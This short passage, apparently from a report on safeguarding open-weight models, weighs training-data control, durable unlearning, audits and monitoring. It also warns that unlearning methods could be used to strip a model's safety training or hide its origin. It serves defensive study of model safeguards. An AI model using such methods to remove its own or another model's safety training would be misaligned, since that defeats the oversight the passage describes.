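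Once a model's weights are released, only changes inside the model are sure to remain. Siddiqui and colleagues consider control of the training data the most robust defence for such models. Xiao and colleagues recommend combining even durable unlearning with independent audits, access controls and monitoring, partly because their retraining tests don't cover every way a capability could return. They also warn that someone could use the same methods to remove a model's safety training or hide where a model came from. An audit should therefore check what an intervention removed besides its stated target.
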